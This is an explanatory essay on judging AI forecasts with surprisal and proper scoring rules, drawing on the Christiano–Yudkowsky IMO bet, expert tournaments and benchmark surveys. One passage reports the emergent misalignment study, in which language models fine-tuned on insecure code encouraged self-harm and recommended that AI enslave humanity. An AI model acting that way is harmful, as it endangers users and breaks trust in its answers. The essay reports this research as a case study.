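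The small experiments usually had a clear score too. TasteVal tested how much this matters by hiding the scoring rule on four tasks, so models had to work out how to measure progress. Opus 5.0 needed slightly less computing than the human experts to reach the same score when it could see the rule, but nearly twice as much when the rule was hidden. The size of this change is uncertain because there were only four tasks, and the experts never attempted them with the rule hidden.

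Few of these experiments involved really new methods. TasteVal classified 540 of the models' final submissions by originality. Many adjusted a known recipe or combined existing parts, and some changed a part. None had a main component that was new to the literature, and neither did any of the human experts' submissions. Accuracy on such work shows that a model can predict how familiar parts behave together. Records of earlier experiments could not have shown directly how much a new arrangement like AlphaStar's league would help.

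For the team strategy game, a language model's predictions would therefore be most useful once the laboratory has a small working version and a few dozen results from it. The model could then rank the next changes, and the laboratory could check the rankings against each new result. Before that point, the model has only general knowledge and a few loosely related cases for predicting whether the whole plan will work. In the closest test of that ability so far, a specially trained system correctly predicted the results of 21 of the 33 unpublished ideas.

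## What does a surprising result show about the forecaster?

A language model that predicts the outcomes of hundreds of small experiments leaves a long record to judge it by. People who forecast large projects like AlphaStar usually made only one or two predictions, so we often have to judge them by a single surprising result.

### Measuring one surprise

Surprisal is minus the logarithm of the probability p that a forecaster gave to what actually happened:

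surprisal = −log₂(p)

The penalty is measured in bits because the logarithm is base 2. An outcome with a forecast probability of 50% carries a penalty of 1 bit, and each halving of the probability adds another bit. If a forecaster gives a project a 90% chance of success and it fails, the failure had a forecast probability of 10%, so the penalty is 3.32 bits. After a 55% forecast, the penalty for the same failure is only 1.15 bits.

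Successes also have some surprisal, unless the forecaster was certain of them. For a calibrated forecaster who says 90%, the surprisal is 0.15 bits nine times out of ten and 3.32 bits the tenth time. The average, 0.47 bits, is the expected surprisal.

| Forecast of success | Bits if it succeeds | Bits if it fails | Expected bits, if calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 55% | 0.86 | 1.15 | 0.99 |
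| 60% | 0.74 | 1.32 | 0.97 |
| 90% | 0.15 | 3.32 | 0.47 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 6.64 | 0.08 |

Even a good forecaster should therefore expect some results to go against the forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives 20 independent projects a 60% chance each, and all 20 succeed. Each success was the more likely outcome, but a calibrated forecaster would see all 20 succeed only about once in 27,000 times. The forecaster is almost certainly underconfident, and a forecast of 95% for each project would have reduced the total log loss from 14.7 bits to 1.5.

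How much one failed forecast should change our view of a forecaster depends on how overconfident we think she might be. Suppose we think there is an 80% chance that she is calibrated and a 20% chance that she is overconfident, with her 90% forecasts coming true only 60% of the time. If one of these forecasts fails, our probability that she is overconfident rises from 20% to 50%, because a failure is four times as likely if she is. If the forecast comes true, that probability falls only to 14%. If being overconfident instead meant that her 90% forecasts came true 80% of the time, a failure would raise the probability only to 33%.

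### A score that rewards honesty

Adding up surprisal over many forecasts gives the logarithmic score, which dates back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952. Some authors treat such scores as rewards and others as penalties (*Proper scoring rules for estimation*, 2025). Here the score is a penalty, so lower is better.

A simpler rule would give forecasters points equal to the probability they assigned to the actual outcome. *Scoring Rules*, a set of course notes by Zhang and Ding, shows that this rule encourages exaggeration. Someone who believes a project has a 60% chance of success, and says so, expects 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 points, but would expect 0.60 points by saying 100%.

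The logarithmic score removes that temptation. Someone who believes 60% expects to pay 0.97 bits for saying 60%, 1.12 for saying 80% and 1.42 for saying 90%. Saying 100% risks an infinite penalty. In general, a person who believes b and says q expects to pay:

−b × log₂(q) − (1 − b) × log₂(1 − q)

This is lowest when b/q = (1 − b)/(1 − q), which requires q = b. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls a scoring rule "strictly proper" if only the honest forecast has the best expected score.

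The Brier score, which uses the squared difference between forecast and outcome, is also strictly proper but penalizes extreme confidence in a wrong forecast less. If a project fails, a forecast of 99% success receives twice the logarithmic penalty of a 90% forecast, while the squared error rises only from 0.81 to 0.98. A judge who thinks a wrong 99% forecast is far worse than a wrong 90% forecast should prefer the logarithmic score.

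The logarithmic score also ignores whether the rest of the probability was close to the outcome, which matters when people forecast dates. Suppose a project finishes in year 3, and two forecasters each gave that year 10%. The first split the remaining 90% equally between years 2 and 4, and the second put it all on year 10. Both receive a penalty of 3.32 bits. Gneiting and Raftery describe the continuous ranked probability score, which accounts for distance. It gives the first forecaster a penalty of about 0.4 years and the second about 5.7.

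The score also separates calibration from skill. If 60% of projects succeed, someone who always says 60% has an average loss of 0.97 bits per project, only slightly less than the 1 bit for someone who always says 50%. Gneiting and Raftery note that forecasts based only on past frequencies often lack sharpness, meaning they spread probability too widely.

### Ten projects, two forecasters

Suppose Ana and Ben forecast the same ten projects, and six succeed. Ana gave every project a 50% chance of success. Ben gave 80% to the six that succeeded and 30% to the four that failed.

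| Outcome | Projects | Ana's forecast | Ana's total bits | Ben's forecast | Ben's total bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 6 | 50% | 6.00 | 80% | 1.93 |
| Failure | 4 | 50% | 4.00 | 30% | 2.06 |
| All | 10 | | 10.00 | | 3.99 |

If the projects were independent, Ben's forecasts gave this set of results a probability of 0.8⁶ × 0.7⁴, or 6.3%, and Ana's gave it 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. The results therefore favour Ben's forecasts over Ana's by about 64 to 1. Statisticians call this ratio a Bayes factor, and Gneiting and Raftery explain that its logarithm is the difference between the two logarithmic scores. Ben's total is about 6 bits lower than Ana's, which matches the ratio because 2⁶ is 64.

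We have to combine the ratio with what we believed before. If we had given Ben's probabilities a 5% chance of being right and Ana's 95%, we should now give Ben's about 77%.

A large win over Ana also doesn't show that Ben's probabilities were right. His own forecasts implied an expected total log loss of 7.9 bits and only a 6.3% chance that every project would turn out the way he thought more likely. He was either lucky or too cautious, and ten projects are too few to tell which. Someone who had said 95% for the six successes and 5% for the four failures would have beaten Ben by more than 9 to 1.

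### When ten results are really one

The 64-to-1 figure comes from multiplying ten probabilities, which is correct only if the projects are independent. Suppose instead that all ten results depend only on how well a new training method scales. Six projects use the new method, and the other four are attempts to do better with an older one.

| How well the new method scales | Six new-method projects | Four older-method projects | Ana's probability | Ben's probability |
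|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very well | Succeed | Fail | 50% | 70% |
| A little | Succeed | Succeed | 0% | 10% |
| Not at all | Fail | Succeed | 50% | 20% |

Ana still gives every project 50%, Ben still gives the six projects 80% and the four 30%, and the results are the same as before. But they show only that the method scales very well. Ben gave that a 70% chance and Ana 50%, so the evidence now favours Ben by just 1.4 to 1.

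Most real cases are between these extremes. When several results share an unknown, Gneiting and Raftery's formula calculates the probability of all the results together for each possible value of the unknown, then takes a weighted average of those probabilities. This gives the same answer as scoring the forecasts one at a time and letting the forecaster learn from each result before making the next forecast.

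For example, suppose Cara thinks there is a 50% chance that a method scales. If it does, each project using it has a 90% chance of success, and otherwise each has a 10% chance. She would initially give each of three such projects a 50% chance. If all three succeed, treating them as independent gives her a log loss of 3 bits. But after one success she would give the next project 82%, and after two she would give the third 89%. Her total loss is only about 1.5 bits when each forecast takes the earlier successes into account.

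A long list of forecasts about AI can be much weaker evidence of a forecaster's skill than it seems. If someone predicted in 2018 that ten different systems would get much better with more computing power, those forecasts may be close to a single prediction, because they all depend on the same assumption.

### Repeated surprise in one direction

Suppose a forecaster gives each of five milestones a 20% chance of happening by a certain date, and all five happen. If the milestones were independent, a calibrated forecaster would see this about once in 3,000 times. The total surprisal is 11.6 bits, compared with an expected 3.6. The forecaster has almost certainly underestimated something that affects all five, such as the pace of progress. But if a single fact decided all five, and the forecaster gave that fact a 20% chance, the surprisal is only 2.3 bits and the result could easily be bad luck.

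A forecaster who finds such an error should correct the shared assumption, because it also affects forecasts that haven't been settled yet. Otherwise the next surprise will probably be in the same direction. Someone who already expects a surprise in that direction should change the forecast now.

Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the rule behind this advice *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. If H is a hypothesis and E is a possible piece of evidence, then:

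P(H) = P(H if E) × P(E) + P(H if not E) × P(not E)

A forecaster's current probability is the average of the probabilities they might hold after seeing the result, weighted by how likely each is. Suppose a laboratory is 60% sure that its method will scale. It thinks a trial run has a 75% chance of going well, and that a good trial would raise its probability to 72%. A bad trial must then lower it to 24%, because 0.75 × 72% + 0.25 × 24% = 60%. The fall is larger than the rise because a bad trial is less likely.

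A sound forecaster can predict the direction of its next revision, as Joe Carlsmith (2023) explains in *Predictable updating about AI risk*. A laboratory can be 75% sure that its estimate will rise, as long as the average change it expects is zero.

In Carlsmith's example, a person is 80% sure that GPT-6, which was then years away, will be "scary smart". If it is, the person will put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50%, and otherwise at 10%. The person's estimate today should therefore be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. An estimate of 10% today would be inconsistent, because the person already expects that GPT-6 will probably raise it to 50%.

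The rule also limits how often large increases can happen. A sound forecaster never has more than a 50% chance of later doubling a probability, or more than a 10% chance of multiplying it by ten. If a 5% forecast had a 60% chance of rising to 10%, those cases alone would bring the average later forecast to 6%, above the original 5%.

Carlsmith applied this to his own record. In 2021 he put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that sufficiently advanced systems would exist by then at 65%. Together these imply a risk of only about 8% if such systems existed. He soon realised that he expected to be much more worried than that when he saw such a machine, and he more than doubled his estimate. He thought he might have received enough new evidence to justify the change, or might have been wrong before. In the second case, he recommends admitting the mistake, because keeping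 the new estimate close to the old one for consistency would preserve the error.

A predictable revision can even move a forecast away from the outcome the forecaster expects. In an example Carlsmith credits to Katja Grace, someone in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead and a 10% chance that any waterfall is deadly, so they put their risk of death at 8%. If there is no waterfall, they will pass a sign further on. They will probably find no sign and raise their estimate to 10%, while still expecting to survive. Similarly, the estimated chance that an unfunded project will succeed will probably rise if the team is likely to get the money, even if the project is still likely to fail.

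These limits apply to carefully considered probabilities, but people often give rough ones. Carlsmith imagines someone who has to state the chance that the next president will be a potato. The person says one in 10^50, then changes it to one in 10^40. A ten-billionfold rise should almost never happen if the probabilities were carefully considered, but this person just had no good way to choose between two absurdly small numbers.

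### How much should a belief move?

Forecasts that keep rising and falling are suspicious even if they have no overall direction. One reader of Carlsmith's essay considered someone whose estimate goes from 20% to 30% and back ten times. For a sound forecaster, each rise has a probability of at most 2/3 and each fall at most 7/8, so the probability of all ten rises and falls is at most (2/3 × 7/8)^10, or about 0.5%.

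Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, developed a general test of this kind. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in a forecaster's probability, p. They measure uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero when the answer is known. For a sound forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

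The proof takes two lines. Let p be today's probability and q tomorrow's. Since the average of q is p:

expected movement = average of (q − p)² = average of q² − p²

expected fall in uncertainty = p(1 − p) − average of q(1 − q) = average of q² − p²

If a question eventually gets a definite answer, all the uncertainty disappears, so expected movement over the whole period equals the starting value of p(1 − p).

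Suppose a forecaster gives a project a 30% chance of success, moves to 90% after a good trial run, and reaches 100% when it succeeds. The movement, which is the sum of the squared changes, is 0.6² + 0.1² = 0.37, while the expected movement is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. This excess doesn't by itself show that the forecaster overreacted, because even a sound 30% forecast produces more movement than expected when it goes straight to 100%. The movement is then 0.7² = 0.49, compared with 0.3² = 0.09 when the forecast goes straight to 0%. With a 30% chance of the first and a 70% chance of the second, the average is 0.21.

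One path of forecasts proves very little about the forecaster. Augenblick and Rabin's simplest bound allows a sound forecaster up to a 57% chance of total movement of 0.37 or more from this starting point. A stricter bound puts the chance of movement above about 2.5 at less than 5%, but reaching that level would take seven swings of 60 percentage points. Small revisions add little because each change is squared, so Irpan's change from 55% to 45% on AlphaStar adds only 0.01. Very low movement on one path also proves nothing. If a project could fail on any of a thousand days but doesn't, a sound forecast of success can rise from 50% to 100% in tiny steps whose squares add up to almost nothing.

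The test is more useful with many paths. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, the movement in their forecasts exceeded the fall in their uncertainty by 20%. People whose forecasts moved a lot on one question tended to show the same pattern on others, so the test seems to measure a lasting habit. Prices on the sports betting market Betfair passed the test, on average, after the researchers removed rapid changes that looked like trading noise.

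A forecast can move too much because the forecaster overreacts to news or forgets earlier evidence. It can move too little because the forecaster underreacts or reads new evidence as support for an existing view. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. Someone who follows AI news might therefore change a forecast too much after each minor announcement and too little after a major result, and the two errors could cancel out in the forecast's total movement.

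The test also can't detect any error in a move that starts from 50%. It needs probabilities, but many AI forecasters publish only an expected date, which can move by any amount without showing an error. If a forecaster's expected date moves from 2050 to 2035, the squared change is 225. A forecaster whose original uncertainty had a standard deviation of 10 years should expect the squared changes to total only 100, the square of 10. With a standard deviation of 30 years, the expected total would be 900 and the change would be unremarkable.

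### The technology or the team?

A forecast that a project will succeed by a certain date is partly a forecast about what people will do. Suppose Dana and Eli both give a project a 10% chance of success within two years, and it succeeds. Each receives a log score penalty of 3.32 bits, even though they had different reasons for doubt.

| | Chance of a serious attempt | Chance of success if the team tries | Surprisal about effort | Surprisal about technology |
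|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 20% | 50% | 2.32 bits | 1.00 bit |
| Eli | 100% | 10% | 0 bits | 3.32 bits |

Dana mostly misjudged how much the team would spend and has little reason to change her view of the method. Eli should seriously consider that he misunderstands the technology. If they had published only the 10%, nobody could tell which mistake each had made. If the team had never tried, Dana and Eli would have learned nothing about whether the method works.

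Secrecy causes a similar problem. An outsider who said on 1 January 2019 that AlphaStar was very unlikely to beat a professional that month could not have known that it had already beaten two in secret. To judge the outsider's understanding of the technology, we would need a conditional forecast, such as how strong AlphaStar would be after a given amount of training.

Errors about effort and technology can also offset each other and go unnoticed. In the discussion of Carlsmith's essay, a reader recalled an argument from around 2018 to 2021, based on OpenAI's report that training compute was doubling every 3.4 months. The argument was that at this rate a training run would cost about a trillion dollars by 2025, so growth would have to stop and progress would probably stall. The reader said compute was actually doubling every six to ten months, and each increase brought more improvement than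 expected. Over three years, the reported rate gives about 1,500 times as much compute, while the slower rates give between 12 and 64 times. Someone who expected fast growth in compute and small gains from it could have forecast the results well while being wrong about both.

These errors are easier to separate if the forecaster decides in advance what a surprise would mean. *Some of my predictable updates on AI* (2023) predicted that Google DeepMind's forthcoming model, Gemini, would score within ten percentage points of GPT-4 on average across many benchmarks. A much better Gemini would make the author slightly more confident that advanced AI was coming soon. A much worse one would suggest slightly slower progress, but also that OpenAI had a larger lead over Google DeepMind than expected, so it would be ambiguous evidence about the technology. The author also warned that fixing the size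 of each revision in advance could make it harder to respond properly to unforeseen circumstances.

### When is a surprise informative?

We can calculate surprisal only if the forecaster stated a probability before the result. Someone who says "I never expected that" may have thought the chance was 2% or 40%, which would make the surprisal 5.6 bits or 1.3 bits. Asking for the probability afterwards doesn't solve this, because people tend to think a known result was more predictable than it was (hindsight bias).

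The question must also be clear, because otherwise the score can depend more on the judge's ruling than on what the forecaster knew. For example, a forecaster might give a program a 90% chance of beating a champion, and the program might win while the champion is playing with unfamiliar equipment. The forecaster's log loss is then 0.15 bits if the judge counts the win and 3.32 bits if not.

A surprise is also hard to interpret without a rival forecast on the same question. If a forecaster gave a project a 90% chance of success and everyone else gave it 95%, its failure is evidence in the forecaster's favour by 2 to 1, because the forecaster thought failure was twice as likely as the others did. Gneiting and Raftery warn against comparing scores from different sets of questions, because some things are easier to predict than others. A forecaster with low surprisal may have chosen easy questions.

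The number of independent projects needed to tell which of two forecasters is better depends on how much their forecasts differ. Suppose one always says 50%, the other always says 90%, and 90% of the projects succeed. The second forecaster's log score is higher by an average of 0.53 bits per project, so evidence of 64 to 1 in their favor takes about 11 projects. If the second forecaster says 60% and 60% succeed, the average advantage is only 0.03 bits, and the same strength of evidence takes about 200 projects.

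## Who was surprised by past results, and how do we know?

In 2021 two AI safety researchers, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, argued about which of them should have been surprised by recent AI results. Christiano expected AI to improve fairly gradually, as cars and semiconductors had, and to change the economy visibly before it became extremely powerful. Yudkowsky expected sudden jumps. He wrote that the sort of people who believed Christiano's account had been caught "flatfooted" by AlphaGo, GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes.

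Christiano replied that AlphaGo had hardly surprised him, and that GPT-3 was much closer to his expectations than to Yudkowsky's. But he thought it was hard to say who had been surprised unless people stated predictions in advance, and he asked Yudkowsky for some. Yudkowsky asked Christiano for predictions too. Yudkowsky gave some credit to Dario Amodei, who was at OpenAI when it built GPT-2 and GPT-3, for predicting them beforehand, but gave Christiano none for finding them unsurprising afterwards.

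### How big a jump was AlphaGo?

Christiano's best evidence, in the transcript of his conversation with Cotra and Yudkowsky, was that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015. Stones are the head start that lets a weaker player compete evenly with a stronger one. The version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui was four or five stones stronger than the best program of four years earlier, and about one of those stones came from using more computing power during play. So this version was close to the trend, and Christiano estimated that the best human players were only one or two stones stronger than this version.

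The later versions were harder to fit to the earlier trend. AlphaGo's self-taught successor was about 3,200 points above the best 2012 program on the Elo scale, a rating calculated from wins and losses. At the earlier pace of about 200 points a year, that gain would have taken 16 years, but it took five. Christiano subtracted a few years because the newer program ran on better hardware and because games against other versions of itself probably inflated its rating. His estimate still rose during the conversation from about five years ahead of trend to about ten, which he agreed was "a lot bigger".

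Yudkowsky's best argument was that someone looking back can try one measure after another until the past looks smooth. He suspected that measuring Go skill in stones understated the differences between top players, and he considered going from a strong amateur to a top professional in four years an enormous leap. He also asked whether any measure of the progress from GPT-2 to GPT-3 would capture the change in kind that many people felt they had seen.

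Christiano answered that his Go graph dated from 2014, before AlphaGo, so nobody had drawn it to explain the result away. This is a good reply for that graph, but by his own figures AlphaGo ended up a decade ahead of the trend. The two men therefore disagreed more about what the jump implied than about its size. Christiano thought such jumps were normal in fields where few people worked and little money was at stake, and that they became rarer as a technology grew valuable. If so, AlphaGo is weak evidence against him. It would be weaker still if he had listed beforehand the fields where he expected jumps.

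Some forecasts from the time survive on Metaculus, a website that combines its members' predictions. One question asked whether an AI would beat a top human Go player in 2016. The median was about 30% before AlphaGo became widely known, and rose to about 90% after DeepMind announced the match with Fan Hui. On a separate question, members gave AlphaGo a 64% chance of beating Lee Sedol. Inside news may have influenced even the 30% forecast, because DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, had already hinted at a breakthrough when the question opened.

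AlphaGo's win has a surprisal of 1.7 bits for someone who gave it a 30% chance, and 0.6 bits for someone who gave it a 64% chance just before the match. A person who remembers the win as a shock and a person who remembers expecting it may therefore both be right, because they may be recalling what they thought in different months.

The records on the other two systems, AlphaFold 2 and GPT-3, are less clear. From early 2019, Metaculus members put the chance of a breakthrough in predicting protein shapes by 2031 above 80%, but they probably expected it much later than 2020, when AlphaFold 2 appeared. Metaculus had no question directly about anything like GPT-3. Members had expected a large increase in model size, but had overestimated progress on one text-prediction benchmark in 2019, mostly because of the question's wording.

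### The Olympiad forecasts

Christiano wanted predictions that could distinguish his view from Yudkowsky's. He imagined five striking events, with Yudkowsky giving each a 20% chance and Christiano giving each 5%. If the events were independent and none happened, the results would favour Christiano by (0.95 / 0.8)^5, or about 2.4 to 1. If exactly one happened, they would favour Yudkowsky by about 2 to 1. But the two had trouble finding such events, because both expected most trends to continue for a while and disagreed mainly about what would come after.

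Christiano and Yudkowsky settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest in which school students attempt six hard problems over two days. Winning a gold medal usually requires solving four or five of them completely. Christiano's first reaction was that an AI gold medal was significantly more than five years away, and he put the chance of one by the end of 2025 below 4%. Yudkowsky put it at 16% or higher.

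Yudkowsky also doubted that anybody could reliably rule out an advance more than about two years ahead. A sceptic who says every year that something won't happen within five years will usually be right, but will still be saying it shortly before it happens. Yudkowsky recalled asking a gathering of leading AI researchers to name the least impressive thing that AI definitely could not do within two years. Only one answered, naming a high score on a test of ambiguous pronouns, and AI reached that score the year after the deadline.

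Christiano then read the previous ten IMO papers, imagining how a very impressive theorem-proving program would do on them. He judged that it could plausibly win gold on two and that four others would be tough but possible. He had forgotten how often four solutions were enough for gold. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* records the final forecasts, made in February 2022. Christiano gave less than an 8% chance of an AI winning a gold medal in any year from 2022 to 2025, and Yudkowsky gave more than 16%. Christiano kept 4% for a harder feat, solving the most difficult problem on the paper, which under his rule was usually problem 6.

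In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google both earned gold-level scores of 35 out of 42 at the IMO. Both solved problems 1 to 5 and failed on problem 6 (Willison, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*). OpenAI's model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or internet access, according to a statement quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*. Christiano confirmed that the gold medal counted. The results did not contradict his forecast about the hardest problem.

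Yudkowsky had given an AI gold medal twice the probability that Christiano had, so he earned one bit of credit. Christiano would have earned only about an eighth of a bit if no AI had won gold. Christiano had at first suggested that someone who trusted the two men equally should give Yudkowsky twice as much weight after a gold medal. A commenter thought a factor of 1.05 was more reasonable, since neither man had spent long on the question, and Christiano largely agreed. Another commenter had estimated 30%, based only on an intuition that the task would be easier than most people thought. By the same scoring, that commenter beat Yudkowsky by almost as much as Yudkowsky beat Christiano.

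Christiano had also written that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and of a sudden takeoff from 30% to 50%. These are large changes, and they concern AI more than the relative skill of two forecasters. He said the bet mostly tested his intuition about theorem proving, a field he had never worked in, and had little bearing on whether progress is gradual in crowded fields.

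Shortly before the 2025 contest, he explained his low estimate in a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. He thought he had overestimated the difficulty of tasks he knew well, having once taken part in the IMO, and that Yudkowsky had naturally picked the topic where they disagreed most. Neither reason concerned the pace of AI, but he added that public AI progress in mathematics had been "near the 90th percentile" of what he expected, and that this mattered more.

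The medal also depended on which problems were set that year. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* points out that the five problems the models solved were all easier than the hardest one DeepMind's AlphaProof had solved in 2024, while the sixth was much harder. With a slightly different mix of problems, the same models could have missed gold, and Christiano would have won the bet with the same understanding of the technology.

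### Remembering what we expected

Most people never wrote down a forecast for AlphaGo or the IMO, and their memories of what they expected are a poor substitute. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff published an experiment on how knowing an outcome changes people's judgment of how likely it was. His participants read about a war that began in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible endings. He didn't tell one group how the war ended, and he told each of the other groups that a different one of the four endings had happened. All the participants then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the description.

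| Ending | Average estimate from people told nothing | Average estimate from people told it happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate, then a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Each of the four endings seemed 15 to 23 percentage points more likely to the people who believed it had happened. At most one ending could be true, so the participants weren't simply recognising the real one. In further experiments, Fischhoff asked people to answer as if they did not know the ending, and they still gave it too high a probability.

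An error of this size can change which forecaster looks better. Someone who would have given a result a 12% chance beforehand, but now recalls 27%, will report a surprisal of 1.9 bits instead of 3.1. If a rival wrote down 20% at the time, the person relying on memory will wrongly seem the better forecaster.

Comparing whole worldviews after the event leaves even more room for error. In *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, the blogger Jotto999 (2022) criticised Yudkowsky for implying that he had a good record without having one. In the comments, Zack Davis cited in Yudkowsky's favour his 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, who had expected programs to be able to use Cyc, a hand-built database of facts, well before they could use ordinary human writing. Language models proved Hanson wrong. Christiano replied that Yudkowsky had argued in the same debate that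 a very small group might quickly take over the world with AI, whereas leading projects now cost billions of dollars. Another commenter objected that OpenAI had only about 30 people when it released GPT-2.

All three points are reasonable, but nobody had agreed beforehand which would count. Davis himself thought such judgments too subjective to be a track record. In his view, explaining afterwards why your worldview was "less surprised" is barely harder than arguing for the worldview itself.

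The same comments include a more useful explanation of one forecaster's surprise. In 2022 DeepMind released Gato, a single system that could play games, hold conversations and control a robot arm, and Metaculus members moved their forecast date for general AI much closer. Yudkowsky mocked them for being so slow, and Kokotajlo agreed, because Gato only combined parts that others had already published. One of the forecasters, who had moved his date from 2034 to 2026, replied that he had mainly doubted whether anyone would bother to combine those abilities in one system. Gato had therefore surprised him much more about laboratories' choices than about their technical abilities.

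### Asking people before they see the result

Researchers can avoid hindsight bias by asking people to predict a result before they learn it. Owain Evans and his colleagues did this in 2025 with a result they called emergent misalignment. They had trained language models to write code with security flaws, and the models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Some answers encouraged users to hurt themselves, and others recommended that AI enslave humanity.

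Before publishing, the team showed other researchers a long list of possible experimental results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers found the real results highly surprising. A follow-up study, *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, took this as a sign of an alarming gap in the field's understanding. Evans told 80,000 Hours, which publishes interviews about AI risk, that he knew of no theory that had predicted the effect.

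Mixing the real results with others was a good precaution, since people who see only one result can guess that it must be the true one. But this was, in Evans's words, "a little survey", and its ratings of surprise aren't probabilities. The team also chose to survey people about this result after finding it remarkable. The answers therefore show that emergent misalignment was unexpected, but not how often researchers fail to foresee results. To learn that, somebody would have to survey researchers about a random sample of experiments.

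### The MATH and MMLU forecasts

Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, started a longer record in 2021 by commissioning forecasts from Hypermind, a forecasting platform, for several benchmarks in each of the next four years. These included MATH, a set of competition problems, and MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level. The forecasters predicted that the best score on MATH in mid-2022 would be 12.7%, but it was 50.3%. Progress on MMLU also exceeded nearly everything they had thought plausible. Steinhardt and other experts he spoke to had informally expected even less progress than the forecasters did.

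Steinhardt then published his own forecasts for June 2023. The best score on MATH was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of his forecast, so he had given a 41% chance to that score or a lower one. The best score on MMLU was 86.4%, at his 66th percentile. Metaculus members did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but badly underestimated the MMLU score for a second time. In July 2022 their median forecast for MMLU was 72.5%, and Steinhardt pointed out then that combining the strengths of two existing models would already give about 74%.

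Some of the first year's error may have come from Hypermind's website. One participant recalled that it limited how widely forecasters could spread their probabilities, so even people who suspected a very high score could not fully reflect that in their forecasts.

Steinhardt also checked the reasons he had published with his forecasts. He had correctly expected that gains on MMLU would come mainly from larger models. On MATH, he had listed most of the right causes but forgotten that larger models would also train on more data. He had also overlooked that a new record-holder could be worse than the old one in some respects. GPT-4, for example, had less training specific to mathematics. His reasoning was therefore a little worse than his forecasting score on MATH suggests.

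### Experts and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger test in 2022, a tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts on particular risks, and others were superforecasters, who have strong records on general forecasting questions. In 2025, the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk tournament* scored the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Four of those 38 were about AI.

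| What happened | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| The score that AI reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The score that AI reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| The score that AI reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| IMO gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated progress on all four. On the IMO, the experts gave about the same probability as Christiano had, and the superforecasters gave a much lower one. If the four results were independent, they would favour the experts' probabilities over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1. But all four depended on how fast language models improved, so the evidence is much weaker than that.

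Some of the experts' advantage could also have come from hearing sooner about Google's Minerva model, which raised the record on MATH from 7% to 50% while the tournament was under way. In the first stage, the superforecasters had given only a 5% chance to a score above 55% by 2024. They later raised their forecasts, but the new forecasts were still too low.

Both groups overestimated progress on climate, so they were not cautious about technology in general. Experts expected direct capture plants to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the plants removed 0.01 million. Experts were more accurate on AI, but the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions in the tournament.

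Individuals in both groups also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The rules did well because many questions concerned rare events or things that change slowly. Predicting no change would have done very badly on MATH. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median was still not clearly more accurate than extending the trend.

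The correlations between people's accuracy on these short-term questions and their views about long-term risks were all close to zero. The organisers had hoped to use accuracy to decide whose warnings about the distant future to trust, but these results gave them no basis for doing so.

### One year of AI progress

In a newer survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, 421 people predicted where AI would stand at the end of 2025. They answered between late 2024 and early 2025. Most were early in their careers, and half expected that by 2030 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with what happened.

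| Measure | When the survey opened, or soon after | Median forecast | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning research (1 = human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
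| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

These forecasters overestimated progress on fixing software and growth in public concern, underestimated cybersecurity, computer use and revenue, and were almost exactly right on the other two measures. Some had assumed that laboratories would avoid publishing high cybersecurity scores, which might attract scrutiny, so their error was partly about what companies would disclose. On software, several noted that scores usually climb quickly to the top of a benchmark once they start rising, but this time the scores stopped short of the top.

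The match on FrontierMath is partly luck. During the survey, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median of forecasts made before the news was about 30% too low, and the median of those made afterwards was about 10% too high.

Respondents were most wrong about revenue. The starting figure was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and the true total by December was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling the corrected figure gives only $19.2 billion. Revenue grew 4.8-fold, so even these respondents, who were unusually bullish about AI, underestimated how much customers would pay for it.

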